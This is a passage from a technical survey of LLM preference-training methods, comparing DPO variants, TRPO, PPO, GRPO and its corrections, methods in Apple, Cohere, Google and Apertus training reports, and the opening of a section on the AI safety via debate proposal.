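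Lu and colleagues named the best result of their search DiscoPOP. It mixes DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss, in proportions that depend on the pair. For a scaled difference z between the two implicit rewards, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) and the exponential loss is e^(−z). The two are almost equal when the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, but at z = −5 the logistic loss is 5.0 and the exponential loss is 148. They report that DiscoPOP reached state-of-the-art performance and worked on tasks outside the search.

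*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that DiscoPOP replaces only the log σ in DPO's loss with another function. DiscoPOP's search therefore kept the difference between log-ratios that Rafailov and colleagues derived. The same paper describes a different kind of search, which learns a loss on simulated control tasks and then transfers it to language models.

DiscoPOP is therefore evidence against the idea that each improvement to the loss needs its own derivation, but not against the usefulness of the original derivation. Its inventors reported its strong results, and neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Li included it. Earlier claimed advantages shrank under tuning, so it would be rash to assume that DiscoPOP's advantage is larger than those of the hand-derived methods.

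### How each prediction did

IPO should help when preferences look unanimous, as they do in datasets with a single judgment per pair, such as UltraFeedback. Yet with tuned settings IPO only tied with DPO, and the tuned value of β may explain why. In both the Llama 8B and the Mistral experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that IPO did best with β at 0.001, which sets its target for the gap between log-ratios at 500. Training had to multiply the odds of the chosen response by e⁵⁰⁰ before IPO's loss began to restrain the policy. One pass through the data at a low learning rate probably left most pairs far short of that, so the feature that distinguishes IPO from DPO had little chance to matter. Li's results don't settle the question, since IPO beat DPO by about three points on the small model and lost by about the same amount on the large one.

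KTO's prediction has hardly been tested, because Li and the survey both used paired data, where its derivation gives no reason to expect an advantage. KTO performed about as well as DPO. In the survey, it scored higher than DPO when training started from either base model and lower when it started from either instruct model. Because KTO is a pointwise method, the capacity argument suggests that it should lose to DPO on paired data of intermediate difficulty. Its reference point z₀ corrects for drift across a whole batch, not for each prompt. But none of these comparisons tested a tuned KTO.

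SimPO's rationale did somewhat better. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score for both Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, as expected if its training score suits chat. With Llama 8B, it led DPO by 2.5 points, within the range of 1.2 to 7.5 reported in the SimPO paper. On maths it was the weakest of the four original pairwise methods at both model sizes, which fits the drop in GSM8K scores in the same paper. The results are consistent with a real but small advantage on chat tests, though they don't show that SimPO's rationale explains that advantage.

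ORPO's prediction failed in a direct test by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, they compared the original one-stage method with a version that began with a separate supervised stage. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the one-stage version scored 14.8 percent and the two-stage version 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4. Using the original loss, with its fine-tuning term, after a separate supervised stage gave only 13.4, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

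The fine-tuning stage that ORPO removes also needs less data than is usually used. With about 21,000 fine-tuning dialogues, 10 percent of the usual number, the methods reached at least 95 percent of their full scores. With 5 percent or less, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO and SimPO, even though ORPO uses odds partly to suit a model that is still learning the task. Keeping a reference model therefore seems to help when the starting model is weak. However, this test used the modified ORPO, and the original fine-tuning term might have helped.

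### Whether the tests could have shown an advantage

One possible objection is that most comparisons leave out the conditions these derivations address. None of the experiments described above deliberately added wrong labels, compared one label per pair with many, or trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from real users. A tie on clean pairs doesn't show how useful KTO would be to a company that has only ratings of single responses.

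Tuning can also hide the benefit of a guarantee. Gorbatovski and colleagues report each method at its best settings, while a guarantee often concerns how bad the result can be at poor ones. In the χPO experiment described earlier, χPO and DPO nearly tied at their best settings, but χPO did much better at a poor value of β, which a table of best scores would have left out.

This objection is strong for KTO and for methods meant to tolerate bad settings. It doesn't apply to ORPO, whose central claim was tested in the right conditions. It applies only partly to IPO, because UltraFeedback did have the single judgments that IPO was designed to handle, and short training with a tuned β was enough for DPO to match IPO.

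Developers mostly compare methods on clean pairs and standard tests, so a benefit that appears only elsewhere gives them little reason to switch. DPO and its relatives score nearly the same on those tests, so performance does little to explain DPO's wider use. The near-ties also fit Lambert's view that the choice among these losses matters much less than the starting model and the data. Familiarity and existing code remain plausible reasons to stay with DPO. To persuade developers to switch, a theorist would need to show that a method prevents a failure in a setting they recognise as their own, for example by flipping a known share of labels in a real dataset and comparing the methods before and after.

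## From TRPO to PPO to GRPO: guarantees given up for simpler training

IPO and χPO added guarantees to a loss that was already simple, whereas reinforcement learning methods moved from guarantees toward simplicity. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) came with a proof that, under certain conditions, no update makes the policy worse. Its successor PPO, the usual algorithm for the third step of RLHF, dropped that proof to shorten the code. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) later simplified PPO by removing its critic.

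### TRPO and monotonic improvement

Each reinforcement learning update relies on estimates of which actions led to more reward in the states the old policy reached. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. After a large update, the new policy may reach different states where the estimates are wrong, and its reward can fall.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how large an update can safely be. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, where each further step into the future multiplies the reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the old policy's average choice in the same state. L estimates the new policy's J from the advantages of its actions, on the assumption that it visits the same states as the old policy. The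 theorem is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max_s KL( old(·|s) ‖ new(·|s) ), with C = 4 · A_max · γ / (1 − γ)²

Here s is a state and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The new policy's true reward is at least its estimated reward minus a penalty, which depends on how much the policy changed in the state where it changed most. If the policy doesn't change, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old). An algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore can't do worse than J(old). If it repeats this step, the true reward never goes down, which researchers call monotonic improvement.

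The penalty is too large for practical use. With γ at 0.99 and A_max at 1, C is 39,600, so an update that changes the policy by a KL divergence of 0.01 in some state has a penalty of 396. The estimated gain from an update is at most A_max / (1 − γ), which is 100, so the theorem can't guarantee that an update of that size improves the policy. Yet Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 as the limit in their robot experiments.

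"Trust Region Policy Optimization" acknowledges that its practical algorithm departs from the theory. The algorithm replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, because the theorem's penalty coefficient, C, would make the steps tiny. The limit applies to the average over states, since limiting every state separately would create too many constraints. The analysis also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. TRPO therefore lacked the theorem's guarantee from the start, and the paper claims only that it "tends to give monotonic improvement".

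The theory still helped by identifying KL divergence as the right quantity to control. TRPO taught simulated hopping and walking robots to move forward, while an older method that made the same kind of update with a fixed penalty taught neither. On a pole-balancing task, the researchers could also limit the maximum KL divergence, as the theory recommends, but this led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average, which is a looser constraint.

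Theorists later closed part of the gap. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound that uses the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (May 2017) proves a limit on how much worse a TRPO-style update can make the policy. PPO, which dropped the KL constraint, followed in July 2017.

### What PPO's clipping does

TRPO solves a constrained optimization problem at every update. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) call TRPO relatively complicated and note that it doesn't work with networks that contain random noise or that share weights between the policy and the critic. PPO requires changing only a few lines of a basic reinforcement learning program.

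Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. TRPO maximises the average of ρ · A within its KL limit. PPO drops the limit and maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

With a clip range of 0.2, the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Value PPO uses | Effect of the gradient |
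|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Makes the action less likely |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Makes the action more likely |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, training has already made a good action 1.5 times as likely. The value stays at 1.2 if the ratio rises further, so this action no longer contributes to the gradient. In the second row, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, and the gradient remains to correct it.

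PPO's objective is a lower bound on the estimate L because it takes the smaller of two values. TRPO's theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward J, using a KL term to connect L to J. PPO drops that term, so its objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on J. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio past 1.2, but updates for other actions can still move the ratio past that limit because all actions depend on the same network weights. Clipping doesn't pull it back.

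Schulman and colleagues also tried KL penalties, which are closer to the theorem. They compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.82, the best penalty with an adjustable weight scored 0.74, and the best with a fixed weight scored 0.72. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39, pulled down by a very bad result on one task.

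The results on 49 Atari games were less one-sided. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, but the older method ACER had the best final performance in 28, compared with 19 for PPO. The researchers called the two methods similar but said PPO was much simpler.

### How much of PPO's success came from its code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO program that the PPO paper had barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate (*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, 2020). These details have little to do with clipping, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 policies for each score in the table.

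| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On every robot, adding the details could change the score more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. With the details, TRPO came close to PPO on two robots and clearly beat it on the third. PPO also scored higher with the details alone than with clipping alone.

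Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping doesn't keep ratios within its range. When an update begins, the new and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the first step is the same with or without clipping, and its size depends on the optimizer. In their experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded 1.2, although the average KL divergence stayed small.

If TRPO performs about as well as PPO when both use the same implementation details, PPO's main remaining advantage is that it is easier to implement. But a developer choosing in 2017 would have compared PPO with its extra details to TRPO without them, so PPO's better scores may also have influenced the choice. Either way, dropping TRPO's KL constraint did not consistently hurt performance on these simulated robots.

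The original theorem is even weaker for language models. Developers usually set γ to 1, as Ahmadian and colleagues note, and this makes C infinite. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by treating a whole response as one action, which makes C depend only on the range of rewards. It then replaces the worst case with a batch average "for tractability", much as TRPO did in 2015. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also start from the bound, so the bound still influences how researchers design updates.

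Even a bound that held exactly would apply only to the reward used in training, so it would not prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward model.

### Two ways to replace the critic

In February 2024, two groups published ways to train language models without PPO's critic, which predicts the reward to provide a baseline for judging the actual reward. Both methods sample several responses to each prompt and use the average reward of those responses as the baseline instead.

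One group was Ahmadian and colleagues, whose case for returning to REINFORCE rested on how little noise there is to remove when training starts from a good language model. Their best method was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator that Kool and colleagues had published in 2019. For k responses, the update moves the weights in the direction

(1/k) · Σ ( r_i − average of the other k − 1 rewards ) · ∇ log π(y_i|x)

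RLOO's baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update. RLOO also treats the whole response as one action, while PPO estimates an advantage for every token, even though the reward model scores only finished responses.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
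| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

These are win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. Plain REINFORCE scored below DPO on both dialogue tests, while RLOO scored higher than all the other methods. The PPO baseline may have been weak, because in the Llama test its responses averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues also say they did not study over-optimisation or check GPT-4's verdicts against human preferences.

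The other group worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO gives each response in a group the advantage

A_i = ( r_i − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and a program finds that only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy has no reward signal to learn from.

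According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the policy. Removing a critic of that size cuts memory from 40 to 22 bytes per parameter, by the byte counts given earlier. But GRPO requires more sampling, which is already the slowest part of training. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

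### GRPO after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made this kind of training famous in early 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first doing supervised fine-tuning, and the model's reasoning improved as its responses grew longer. Many researchers then tried to reproduce the result.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two early reproductions, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used PPO. Researchers could therefore get similar behaviour without GRPO, so its contribution to DeepSeek's success is uncertain.

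GRPO nevertheless became a standard reference point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents RLOO as a variant of GRPO, although the RLOO estimator is about five years older. Both methods drop the critic, and RLOO has the cleaner mathematical justification. The success of DeepSeek's models may have done more for GRPO's reputation than any property of its formula.

DeepSeek also used GRPO for its V2 and V3 models, but these don't count as adoption here because DeepSeek invented the method. The uses outside DeepSeek described below are all in research models, so they are weak evidence of how the largest developers train their models.

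### Biases in GRPO's formula

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO's update with the true gradient of the average reward and found two discrepancies.

The first comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token's share is −0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, and it favours short correct answers over long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same length bias and traces much of it to training on incorrect responses.

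Dividing by the standard deviation causes the other discrepancy, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In a group of 64 answers with one correct, the standard deviation is 0.124, so the division multiplies advantages by about 8. With 32 correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles them.

*What Broke & Why* describes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards as giving very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones, but only the rare answers to those prompts get larger advantages. With one correct answer in 64, that answer gets an advantage of 7.9 and the others get about −0.13, for an average size of 0.25. With an even split, every advantage has a size of 1. A developer might want rare successes to count for more, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

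Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. RLOO would give 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33, which are the same values multiplied by 4/3. A constant factor has much the same effect as a different learning rate, so the corrected method is essentially RLOO with PPO's clipping.

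Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter, with similar accuracy. This casts some doubt on the idea that longer responses always reflect better reasoning.

They also checked five open-source PPO programs, and all five divided by response length, which PPO's formula doesn't do. The error was older than GRPO. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. As with the details Engstrom and colleagues found, developers who thought they were running PPO were running something slightly different.

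### Which corrections researchers used

Liu and colleagues also argue for dropping the KL penalty when a program checks the model's final answers against the correct ones. Unlike a reward model, such a program doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Without the penalty, developers don't need the reference model.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use software tools in mathematics, follows part of this advice. Its objective omits the KL penalty but still divides by response length and the standard deviation, more than a year after Liu and colleagues described the biases. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeats some of its experiments with the corrected formula and finds the same trends as with standard GRPO.

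*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* adopts the change that removes a network and leaves out the two that would mainly have made the update match its stated objective. One paper can't establish a general pattern, but if the corrected formula rarely changes accuracy, researchers have little reason to switch unless long responses are slowing them down. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO for a similar situation, when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

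### Why developers kept using online reinforcement learning

Lambert reports that online reinforcement learning still prevails in leading models. Simplicity can't explain this, because DPO is still easier to run than PPO, RLOO or GRPO.

Better performance could explain it. PPO's advantage over DPO was largest on hard programming problems, where a program supplied the reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of Li's three GRPO versions beat DPO by about nine points on GSM8K, though not on the harder MATH problems. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the same version scored slightly lower than DPO on GSM8K, 32.5 percent to 34.0. Li did not run GRPO on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

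In Li's experiments, GRPO, an online method, needed two processors per run, while the offline methods needed one. The other two versions of GRPO scored only 39.6 and 5.2 percent, both at an earlier checkpoint, so a small change to an online method can ruin a run.

Developers have another reason to accept these drawbacks when a program can check answers. Checking takes little compute, so online training can keep generating and scoring new answers from the current policy. DPO can use the same program to build preference pairs, but basic DPO keeps those pairs fixed while the policy improves. In open-ended chat, people or a reward model must judge the responses, so scoring new ones takes more work and is less reliable.

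Checkable tasks also made reinforcement learning simpler. A program replaces the reward model, the group average replaces the critic, and without a KL penalty the reference model is unnecessary too. Only the policy remains, at 18 bytes per parameter, slightly less than the 20 bytes for DPO. Developers who turned to online training for reasoning models therefore had a much lighter option than the four-network system behind InstructGPT. Sampling still takes most of the time, so simplicity can't explain why they preferred online training to DPO, but it can help explain why they would choose GRPO over PPO.

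Performance thus seems to have mattered more than simplicity in the choice between online and offline training, but less in the choice among online methods. The abstract of *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, gives both kinds of reason, crediting the method with improving mathematical reasoning and using memory more efficiently than PPO.

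## Derived methods in the training reports of Apple, Cohere, Google and Apertus

GRPO first reached released models through DeepSeek, the company that invented it. Researchers who work near a training team can explain a method's mathematics in person and fix its code when a run fails, so a difficult derivation may be less of an obstacle there. Training reports from Apple, Cohere, Google DeepMind and the Swiss project Apertus provide a test of this idea, because each describes a method with a substantial derivation, and the methods' developers differed in how closely they worked with the teams that used them.

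### Apple: mirror descent without a critic

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes a model of about three billion parameters for phones and computers and a larger one for servers. Apple's reinforcement learning algorithm, MDLOO, combines RLOO's baseline with mirror descent policy optimization, which Tomar and colleagues published in 2020.

Mirror descent improves the policy in rounds. At the start of each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage A, its reward minus the average reward of the others. The update then aims to maximise

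E[ A(x, y) ] − γ · KL( new ‖ old )

Here, old is the policy at the start of the round and γ is the weight of the penalty. The objective has the same form as RLHF's, so the best new policy is proportional to old(y|x) · e^(A/γ). If γ is 1 and four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the ideal update multiplies the first response's probability by 2.7 and the others' by 0.72, before rescaling. A separate KL penalty, inside the reward, keeps the policy near the reference model.

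Unlike PPO's clipping, this KL penalty pulls the policy back when it has moved too far, and it is closer to the penalty in TRPO's theorem. Apple describes the algorithm without citing a theorem about the result. It reports, without giving scores, that MDLOO worked better than PPO in its setting and that the leave-one-out baseline made training more stable than a running average did. In earlier tests on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues found that clipping beat KL penalties. MDLOO also differs from PPO in having no critic, so Apple's comparison doesn't show how much mirror descent contributed.

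Apple also trained models with DPO, IPO and rejection sampling (fine-tuning on the best of several responses). A reward model then picked the best response to each prompt from this "committee" of models, and the small model was trained on more than a million of those responses. Apple is therefore a documented user of IPO outside Google DeepMind, although it doesn't report how much IPO helped.

### Cohere: a policy that cannot be improved

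Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters for business use. Cohere trained separate experts for areas such as code and safety and then averaged their weights. For instruction following it used self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO), which involves two policies. The first, π, answers the prompt, and the second, π†, reads that answer and tries to write a better one:

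min over π, max over π† of E[ P(y₂ preferred to y₁) − β · KL( π† ‖ π_ref ) + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ]

Here y₁ is the first answer and y₂ is the revision. Training makes π† better at revising and moves π towards answers that π† cannot improve.

The best reviser follows from the same algebra as DPO, including a sum over all responses that nobody can compute. An exact copy of y₁ beats y₁ half the time by definition, so comparing y₂ with such a copy cancels the sum:

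P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1/2 + β · log( π†(y₂|x, y₁) / π_ref(y₂|x, y₁) ) − β · log( π†(y₁|x, y₁) / π_ref(y₁|x, y₁) )

This equation is about two particular responses, so it doesn't depend on the source of the pairs, while IPO's target includes a response's chance of beating a random response from that source. Cohere presents SRPO's independence from the data source as an advantage, along with the option of having the finished model revise its own answers.

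Cohere tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO and reports that SRPO did best across its evaluations, but gives no scores. It used SRPO again in the final stage of training, this time averaging log-probabilities over tokens to control for length. With this averaging, the terms that cancel in the derivation no longer cancel exactly, as also happens with length-normalised DPO.

### Cohere: contrastive policy gradient

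Where Cohere had rewards, it used contrastive policy gradient (CoPG). The method subtracts the KL cost from each response's reward:

R_β(y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The loss is the sum of the squared differences in R_β between all pairs of responses to a prompt, divided by one less than the number of responses. This works because, by DPO's derivation, R_β equals β · log Z(x) for every response under the best policy, so all the differences are zero. In the earlier example with three responses, the best policy gives A, B and C an R_β of 1.143 each. Under the unchanged reference model, the values are 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is 3.

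According to Cohere, CoPG has strong theoretical guarantees, notably that it estimates the best RLHF policy even from a fixed dataset. It needs no critic or clipping, and it is equivalent to RLOO when the policy generates all the responses. The guarantee depends on how well the data covers the possible responses, as does DPO's equivalence to RLHF.

CoPG can also be trained on preference pairs. If the chosen response gets a reward 1/2 higher than the rejected one, the loss equals the IPO loss multiplied by β². Cohere trained its code expert on both preference pairs and responses scored with a reward. The reward was the share of unit tests the response passed, or −1 if it contained no code.

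Cohere needed more than the theory to keep training stable. For code, it started from a merged model, mixed in supervised fine-tuning, and merged the result with the model from before reinforcement learning. Cohere's description of its methods includes no comparison of CoPG with PPO or GRPO.

### Google: best-of-N distillation

Google provides much less evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, says in one sentence that reinforcement learning used improved versions of BOND and of two techniques for averaging model weights.

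BOND stands for best-of-N distillation. Sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward improves quality, but it multiplies the cost of every answer. Distillation trains the policy to write such answers at the first attempt. Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. If ties are rare, best-of-N sampling produces y with a probability of about

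N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x)

With N at 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. No response can become more than 16 times as likely, which sets a firm limit on drift, similar to χPO's. The formula also describes the best RLHF policy when the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(N−1). Its normalising constant is N, so the sum that blocked a direct solution for RLHF is no longer a problem.

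Google DeepMind gives no reason for using BOND and describes no comparison with a simpler algorithm. Gemma 3 scored far higher than Gemma 2, but its post-training also relied on a large teacher model and a new mix of rewards, so the improvement is weak evidence of BOND's effect.

### Apertus: ranks in place of rewards

*Apertus* (2025) covers two Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers also released their data and code. The developers trained both models with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which replaces a response's reward with its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. A rank of 0.9 means the response scores at least as well as 90 percent of the reference model's responses.

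Whatever the rewards are, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the normalising constant easy to calculate:

Z = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

DPO needs pairs because it can remove Z only by subtraction. QRPO knows Z, so it can train on one response at a time, with the loss

( rank − β · log Z − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

With β at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives a top-ranked response 10 times the probability the reference model gives it, and a median response about one-fifteenth.

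*Apertus* gives detailed reasons for choosing QRPO. PPO and GRPO need careful tuning and a lot of compute, while DPO uses only relative judgments and can make both responses in a pair less likely. QRPO trains offline like DPO but can also use scores from any judge. The team needed to use scores because a language model graded responses to controversial prompts against a charter of Swiss values.

The team used less of the theory than these reasons suggest. For ordinary prompts, it picked one response that outscored all ten samples from Apertus and one from below the 20th percentile. The ranks in training were therefore either 1 or at most about 0.2, which is not much more informative than a label of good or bad. Ten samples also give only a rough rank, and small differences in rank have large effects. The team divided β by response length, to about 0.03 on average, and at that value a change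 of 0.1 in rank changes a response's target probability by a factor of 28. With β divided by length, the formula for Z is exact only if rank doesn't depend on length, but rank does depend on it when the judge favours long answers.

The team ran DPO on the same pairs. DPO and QRPO did about equally well at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. Length normalization helped both.

### Nash learning from human feedback

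*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023) departs further from RLHF than any of these methods because it drops the single reward score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the method does this because such scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. A policy that always writes A then scores the same as any other, although one that always writes C would beat it 70 percent of the time.

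Munos and colleagues instead treat training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the one whose answer is preferred wins. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. In the example, the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time, and no rival beats it more than half the time. A KL penalty weakens this guarantee slightly, because a rival can then win more than half the time by moving further from the reference model.

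"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that the equilibrium with a penalty exists and is unique, and that its algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to it. The convergence proof applies to policies stored as tables with a separate entry for every response, not to neural networks. The paper also tests neural versions on Reddit summaries. Nash-MD is harder to run than DPO because training needs a model that judges pairs of responses, as well as responses from a rival policy that blends the current policy with the initial one.

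None of the four developers reports using Nash learning for preference training. Cohere came closest with SRPO, whose objective is almost the same except that the second player sees the first player's answer. Four reports are too few to show that nobody has used Nash learning in a released model.

### Whether closeness to the training team explains use

| Method | Model | Overlap between the method's authors and the model's | Simpler methods tried |
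|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | Apple's 2024 models | None | PPO, which did worse |
| SRPO | Command A | Includes the lead author | SLiC, IPO and DPO, which did worse |
| CoPG | Command A | Includes the lead author | None reported |
| BOND | Gemma 3 | 17 of 20 authors | None reported |
| QRPO | Apertus | Same university, at least | DPO, which tied at 8B and did worse at 70B |

QRPO comes from a laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne, one of the two universities behind Apertus, and both projects built their code on the same research template. The QRPO paper appeared only about two months before the Apertus report, so the Apertus team probably knew of the method before the paper was published.

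The alternatives that the Apertus team discussed are further evidence that closeness to a method's inventors matters. The team wanted a method that learns offline from scores, and CoPG, published in 2024, does that. Yet the team mentions only PPO, GRPO and DPO as alternatives when explaining its choice. At Cohere, IPO and DPO performed similarly in safety training, and the company used IPO, whose first author, Azar, is on Command A's author list. When two methods perform similarly, having the inventor of one on the team may be enough to decide between them.

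This doesn't mean that the mathematics persuaded the training teams. Seventeen of BOND's 20 authors are among Gemma 3's contributors, so the method may have come from the work on Google's models, and the developers would then not have adopted it from outside. SRPO's inventors also had a stake in the comparisons that favoured it.

Apple's case shows that a lab can adopt a method without close ties to its inventors. No one who wrote the mirror descent paper is listed among the report's contributors, so this is the clearest case of adoption by people other than the inventors. The method was four years old, and Apple's version needed no critic. Close ties don't guarantee adoption, either. Azar and Matthieu Geist co-wrote the Nash learning paper and worked on Command A, and Olivier Bachem and Sertan Girgin co-wrote it and worked on Gemma 3, but neither team reports using the paper's method.

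Use by an inventor's own organisation is also different from wider adoption, which GRPO has achieved. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model unconnected with DeepSeek, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that uses a variation of GRPO on tasks whose answers a program can check. Outside teams could try QRPO just as easily, because *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) came with code for a popular Hugging Face training library, which the Apertus team also used. But QRPO has no famous model like DeepSeek-R1 that would give outside teams a reason to try it.

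## Debate: a proposal valued mainly for its guarantees

Debate is aimed mainly at future models whose work is too hard for people to check, whereas QRPO and the other methods in those training reports were designed for models that developers train today. Its supporters value it for theorems about how a weak judge could supervise much more capable systems. But debate makes training more complicated, so a developer who cares only about simplicity has no reason to use it.

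### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

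A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. If a traveller asks where to go on holiday, one agent might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the agents still disagree, rather than compare everything about the two places.

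Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to work out how much a judge could supervise through debate. They replaced the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

| Help the judge receives | Questions the judge can settle | Complexity class |
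|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer alone | P |
| One agent proposes an answer | Those whose answers it can check | NP |
| One agent answers and another objects | Those it can settle after hearing the best objection | Σ₂P |
| Two agents debate for a polynomial number of turns | Those that need only polynomial memory, even if they take exponential time | PSPACE |

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which the best possible play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

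Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice, the first agent, claims there are 170. She has to split her count in two, perhaps into 95 primes up to 500 and 75 above it. Bob, her opponent, challenges the second figure, which should be 73, and Alice splits that range in two as well. After about ten splits, only one number is left. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that number is prime. A debate about all the numbers up to 2^100, which are far too many to check one by one, takes about 100 splits.

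Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies, because nobody expects real networks to solve everything in PSPACE. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a judge that saw six pixels of each image. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob can catch Alice only if he knows the correct count for each range, which may be impossible in practice for numbers up to 2^100.

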